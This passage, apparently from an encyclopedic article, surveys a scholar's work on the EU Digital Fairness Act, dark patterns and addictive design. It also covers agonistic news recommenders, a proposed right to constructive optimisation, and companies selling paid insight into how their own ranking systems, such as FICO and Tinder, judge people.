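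Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, defended the choice by saying that many adults like streaks for sport or for learning languages, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*. This is a fair point, and the fitness apps in Sax's thesis illustrate it well, because the same streak may keep one runner healthy and push another to run on a bad knee. But it supports making streaks opt-in at least as well as it supports turning them on by default. Of the respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred to opt in. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the Parliament, fears that the off switch will become another "stupid cookie banner".

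Article 10 partly meets the first demand. It would forbid all traders with an online interface, not only platforms, to run it in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate" consumers. This would close much of the gap the DSA leaves for health apps. The article also repeats the word Sax complains about, and Ströbele Romero reports that the text in turn explains "dark patterns" as interfaces that deceive or manipulate. It also covers interfaces that otherwise distort consumers' economic behaviour, a more familiar test than the brief's ban on design that subjects users to a provider's interests.

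The proposal partly meets the second demand, but in a different way. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision. They see this as confirming how lawyers had already come to read the directive. The change matters for free apps, whose users may never buy anything.

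The Commission states that it is carrying over the substance of the old general clause, so the third demand seems to have had little success. Any breach of the new digital rules would, however, automatically count as unfair. The Commission also keeps the average consumer but rewords the rule on vulnerability. The new wording replaces infirmity with disability, keeps age and credulity, and adds a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make people vulnerable. The rule still does not treat all consumers as vulnerable, and a craving at nine o'clock is unlikely to be grave enough to qualify. Some members of the Parliament want to go further. Christel Schaldemose, a social democrat, told its consumer committee that "we are all at risk" online.

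The snack-bar advertisement might still be illegal under Article 12, which would forbid advertisers to target people by profiling them with sensitive data, including health data. If a food diary counts as health data, the user would not need to show that the advertisement affected anyone's decision. The preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment also included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this ban is missing from the article.

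The Commission consulted on reversing the burden of proof before it drafted the proposal, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), Elisa Rudolph, a lawyer for the German online retailers' association bevh, says that traders will now have to prove they did not know that an advertising audience included vulnerable customers. She objects that nobody could know this with enough certainty. Two of the new rules, on advertising to minors and on personalised prices, apply only when a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" whom it is dealing with, and neither requires traders to gather extra data to find out. Even if Rudolph is right about the burden of proof, her point concerns the audience for an advertisement, while the fifth demand would make traders answer for their designs in general.

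The sixth demand is still open. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the relationship between the proposal, existing consumer law and the DSA needs clarifying, and links to the brief by Albert and colleagues on this point. This shows that people in the debate are reading Sax's work, but not that it shaped the Commission's text. BEUC had also asked for an update of the law's core concepts, and the Parliament had called for rules on addictive design as early as December 2023.

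Industry had opposed a new law from the start. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing EU law already dealt with the harms. Domínguez de Olazábal partly agrees. She thinks existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but complains that regulators have had to prove unfairness case by case and that the practices have spread regardless. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* cites a 2022 study for the Commission that found at least one dark pattern on 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps. If existing law already prohibited most of these, enforcement has been the larger failure, and the fines and the blacklist may matter more than new definitions of diligence or vulnerability.

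Companies also dispute the evidence for the new law. DigitalEurope's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026) claims that the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board found it insufficiently robust. The opinion it cites dates from October 2024 and concerns the Commission's review of the existing directives, not the impact assessment published with the proposal. That assessment estimates that the new measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how one values time that people spent on an app and would rather have spent elsewhere.

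## Recommender systems, transparency and AI

News publishers have far more articles than anyone can read, so many use recommender systems. These are a harder case for Sax than health apps, because a publisher may steer readers for the good of democracy as well as for money.

### Agonism and the news

Most researchers in this field want recommenders to offer diverse news. In *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, Sax (2022) asks what should be diverse. It could be the topics, the viewpoints or the owners of the outlets. Researchers value diversity because it helps democracy work, so the answer depends on what they think democracy is for. Sax found that they relied mostly on liberal and deliberative theories of democracy. In liberal theories, citizens should respect basic rules and institutions and are otherwise left alone. In deliberative theories, associated with the German philosopher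 Jürgen Habermas, citizens should reason together as equals and, ideally, reach an agreement they can all regard as legitimate.

Sax wanted to add agonism, and drew mainly on the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe. Mouffe holds that some political conflicts have no rational solution. Democracies value both liberty and equality, for example, and every way of balancing them favours one and limits the other. The danger is that people come to see one side's balance as simply rational, and treat anyone who objects as suspect. Mouffe therefore wants to keep conflict going but make it productive. Opponents may attack each other's views fiercely as long as they accept each other as legitimate participants. She calls this agonism, and contrasts it with antagonism, in which opponents are enemies who want to exclude or destroy each other.

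Sax applies this to the arguments over Covid-19. An agonistic debate would have room for people who wanted to eliminate the virus, people who wanted to reopen the economy and accept more deaths, medical experts and vaccine sceptics, including angry ones. It would exclude claims that those in power were criminals out to harm the population, because such claims deny opponents any legitimate place in the debate. Sax admits that this line is hard to draw, and that whoever draws it gains the kind of power agonists want to question.

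He also mentions an objection from the media scholar Lincoln Dahlberg, who thinks Mouffe reads Habermas too narrowly. Sax sets the objection aside, but if deliberative theory can allow for contestation and emotional speech, a recommender based on it need not differ much from an agonistic one.

### What an agonistic recommender would do

Designers build recommenders around metrics, which are numbers the software tries to raise. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, developed a typology of democratic recommenders. Her suggestions included showing more emotional and provocative content and more content from marginalised groups. Sanne Vrijenhoek and her co-authors later proposed metrics for both.

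Sax thinks these metrics suit agonism only if the software doesn't simply maximise them. Readers who get provocative articles on every topic, or a long run of them on immigration, may come to see the other side as enemies. Social media already carry this risk. According to the DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, optimising for engagement rewards sensational and emotionally charged stories. An agonistic recommender would have to provoke people more selectively.

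Sax's idea for getting the amount of provocation right comes from *Are we human, or are we users?*, a position paper he had written with nine others (Reuver, Mattis and colleagues, 2021). They wanted to nudge readers towards a wider range of viewpoints, but expected people to differ in how much diversity they would accept. They therefore suggested using language-analysis software to estimate each reader's "latitude of diversity", and adjusting the recommendations so as not to scare anyone away. Sax imagined doing the same with provocation, using software to estimate how much a reader could take before she started to regard her opponents as illegitimate. He conceded that nobody could yet do this reliably.

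Tailoring the amount of conflict to each reader fits badly with the rest of Sax's work. A publisher that knows how much provocation a reader can take also knows how to push her past that point. Sax does warn of the general danger that the search for better metrics gives publishers a constant reason to collect more data, and with it more power over readers. Tailoring also creates a problem for agonism in particular. If software privately sets how much conflict each reader sees, readers will find that choice hard to contest because they don't know what anyone else is being shown.

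It is also unclear how much a different selection of news would achieve. *It ain't easy* reports an experiment in which 715 people read news with varying amounts of activating language and alternative voices. The differences had at best very small effects on their support for policies, tolerance and political participation. One session can't show what years of reading would do, but the result fits Sax's suspicion that serving people the "correct" media diet is of limited use.

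Sax also asks who controls the recommender inside a news organisation. If journalists stay out of its design, technologists and business managers gain influence over what people read, but journalists who take part may change what they write because they know how the ranking works. Sax doesn't prefer either arrangement, but he complains that outsiders can rarely tell which one a publisher has chosen and so don't know who to raise objections with. He concludes that recommenders are promising but only "a very partial answer" to the problem of news diversity.

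### A right to constructive optimisation

Sax, Naudts, Helberger and Veale then extended this concern about control from news to platforms in general. *Toward Constructive Optimisation* (2024), their chapter of the second BEUC report, proposes a "stack approach" that covers all the technical and human layers behind a recommendation. These include management's goals, performance reviews, hiring, data collection and the design of the screen. They object to treating a recommender as a single piece of software that a regulator can examine on its own. If a company promotes engineers who keep users online for longer, a regulator who reads only the ranking code will not find out why the code works as it does. Sax and his co-authors admit that their approach can be overwhelming and that the resulting analysis may feel fragmented.

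*A Right to Constructive Optimization* (Naudts, Helberger and colleagues, 2025), by the same four authors, proposes a right that people would hold, as democratic citizens as well as consumers, against very large online platforms, which the DSA defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms would have to respect people's interests when deciding what to optimise for, both in their content policies and in their recommendation technology. They would also have to promote people's effective enjoyment of fundamental rights and civic values online, which is much more demanding than not manipulating anyone.

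The authors justify the right by arguing that the largest platforms perform a public function, even if society could also organise that function in other ways. They take the values it should serve from the American philosopher Iris Marion Young. These are self-development, the ability to develop and use one's capacities, and self-determination, having a say in one's own actions and in the conditions under which one acts. Recommenders should promote both under conditions of inclusivity, political equality, reasonableness and publicity.

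Young presented those four conditions as ideals of deliberative democracy. So three years after Sax complained that research on news recommenders relied too heavily on deliberative theory, he co-wrote an article that also relies on it. Young also defended emotional speech and storytelling, and worried that demands for calm argument silence some groups, which makes the conflict milder. But Mouffe would ask who decides what counts as reasonable, and she would trust the largest platforms least with that decision.

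The DSA does not contain this right. The authors criticise the act's approach to recommenders and offer the right as a different standard, which could also guide how legal initiatives already under way are interpreted. Article 27 of the act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. The very largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on users' personal data, as Tech Policy Press' *Moving Toward More Responsible Recommendations* notes. A user can therefore learn something about how a feed works and switch off personalisation, but these two rules let the company decide what the feed is for.

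A right to constructive optimisation would limit that freedom. It would be hard to enforce in court, since a judge would have to decide whether a video feed promotes self-development. Regulators could use it more easily. When they review the risk assessments that the largest platforms already have to write, they could ask what a company's internal targets do for its users.

### Selling the rules of the game

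Companies often resist demands for transparency by saying that people would use the information to game the system. In *From threat to opportunity*, Sax and Wang (2025) define gaming as a strategic attempt to get a better outcome than the system is designed to give. Gaming is possible because software has to rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what its designers care about. The designers of a dating app, for example, can't know in advance which couples will be happy. The app takes in data such as age and interests, calculates something like the chance that a match leads to a date, and uses that as a proxy for a successful relationship. Users can easily change the data they enter, for instance by lying about their age, but they have much more trouble influencing a formula they have never seen.

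Sax and Wang noticed that some companies had begun to sell help with gaming their own systems. Sax and Wang call this business model "gaming-the-system-as-a-service". The company keeps its system largely obscure and charges customers for partial insight into it, or for coaching by people who know how it works. It thus sells transparency, which it would otherwise treat as a threat, as a premium feature.

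Their working example is the FICO score, which American lenders use to predict whether people will repay their debts. Since 2012 its owner has sold explanations of the score through myFICO. Sax and Wang give the price of a report as $19.95 for data from one credit bureau and $59.85 for all three. The customer learns that payment history accounts for 35 per cent of her score, the amounts she owes for 30, the length of her credit history for 15, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10 each. She can also see how she rates on each factor, and use a simulator to see how 24 changes, such as applying for a mortgage, might affect her score.

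"Gaming" is an odd word for much of this. Someone who learns that payment history matters most and starts paying her bills on time is doing what the score's designers want. The example also shows that a company can charge people to find out how it judges them, and one can object to that without calling it gaming.

The other example, Tinder Concierge, fits the word better. In March 2020 the dating app Tinder told some users that its experts would help them "craft the perfect profile" for $20 to $50 a month. Tinder never launched the service in that form, but in 2023 it tested a $500-a-month package that included a version of it. Users have long shared theories about how Tinder ranks profiles, such as that swiping right too eagerly makes a profile less visible. Sax and Wang defend using an abandoned product by arguing that critics who wait for a launch will always be late. This is reasonable,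 but because the service never launched as announced, they can only guess what the experts would have advised.

Sax and Wang's first objection concerns incentives. Nobody would pay for coaching on a ranking that everyone understood, so a company that sells such help has a reason to keep its system obscure or make it more so. They call the practice exploitative, meaning that it takes unfair advantage of a vulnerability for one's own benefit. Tinder's users want love and companionship, and FICO's customers are afraid of bad credit. Sax and Wang reject the defence that Tinder is just a dating app that nobody has to use, arguing that EU law also protects people who choose to use a service, that intimacy is a basic need, and that the same model can spread to areas where more is at stake. The incentive argument is their strongest, although they don't show that either company made its system more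 obscure to sell explanations.

They also object that such services let people pay to win. In a video game this mostly annoys other players, but Sax and Wang, citing the political philosopher Michael Walzer, argue that money should not decide who gets ahead in areas such as education and health care. They extend the point to credit, and more cautiously to dating, since people with a partner can share a mortgage or the rent. They don't discuss one difference between these two cases. Dating profiles compete for attention, so one user's paid advantage is partly another's loss, and the coaching would be worth little if everybody bought it. Paying bills on time doesn't lose its value in the same way when others do it too.

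Finally, Sax and Wang argue that selling transparency damages it as a democratic value. Citizens need to understand automated decisions in order to challenge them, and those who most need an explanation, such as people trapped in debt, are often least able to buy one. A company can also choose what to reveal. A dating company might advise users on their photos without disclosing racial bias in which profiles it shows to whom. Customers busy following its tips may be less inclined to ask about such bias. This last effect is plausible, but Sax and Wang support it with theory, not evidence about actual customers.

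Whether services like these would comply with the DSA's transparency rules is a question they leave open.

Van den Boom (2025), in *The Right to Game AI-Systems*, makes the same complaint that companies present gaming as a threat, but also defends gaming itself. Van den Boom argues that in insurance, health and welfare, gaming an AI system can be a legitimate and necessary way to resist decisions that people cannot see into or influence. The proposed right is deliberately speculative and meant to make readers question the usual view of gaming. Van den Boom connects it with ethical hacking, in which people break into systems to expose their faults.

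The two positions are compatible, because Sax and Wang object to the owner of a system selling the advantage, and someone who works out the rules for herself pays the owner nothing. Their worry about equality still applies, though, because people with time and technical skill will game a welfare system better than those who most need its help. If the budget is fixed, someone who games the system successfully may also take money from another applicant. A right to an explanation and an appeal would help more people than a right to game the system, if the explanation is free and the appeal works.

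In October 2017, Sax had already taken part in an Amsterdam discussion with Helen Nissenbaum on obfuscation, a related form of resistance in which people feed a system misleading data to protect themselves from surveillance.

### Writing for a wider public

In his 2016 article on big data, Sax concluded only that companies might lack an ethical justification for keeping the proceeds of new insights, not that the profits belong to the people whose data they used.

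Most of his commentary in 2021 was about health technology. In an article for the Dutch journal *Privacy & Informatie*, he expected health apps to become even more popular because employers and insurers were promoting them. The article's title calls manipulation "the real problem" in these apps. The Institute for Information Law also lists two opinion pieces from that year. He co-wrote one, on CoronaCheck, for *NRC Handelsblad*. The title of the other, which he wrote alone, warns visitors to "Dokter Quin" that they will pay the bill for technological quackery.

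His 2023 essay on effective altruism appeared in that year's second issue of *De Nederlandse Boekengids*, a Dutch review of books. Its title translates as "Utilitarianism 'on steroids': effective altruism, longtermism and being handed over to big tech". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority. In 2025 the newspaper *Trouw* published his opinion piece "AI wordt alleen té slim, als we onszelf dom voordoen" ("AI will only become too clever if we act stupid").

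In his academic work, Sax discusses AI mainly as the software behind rankings and recommendations. He considers the usual sharp distinction between automation and human involvement artificial, and writes in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* that people always help set the selection criteria and design the interface. The stack approach applies the same idea to regulation.
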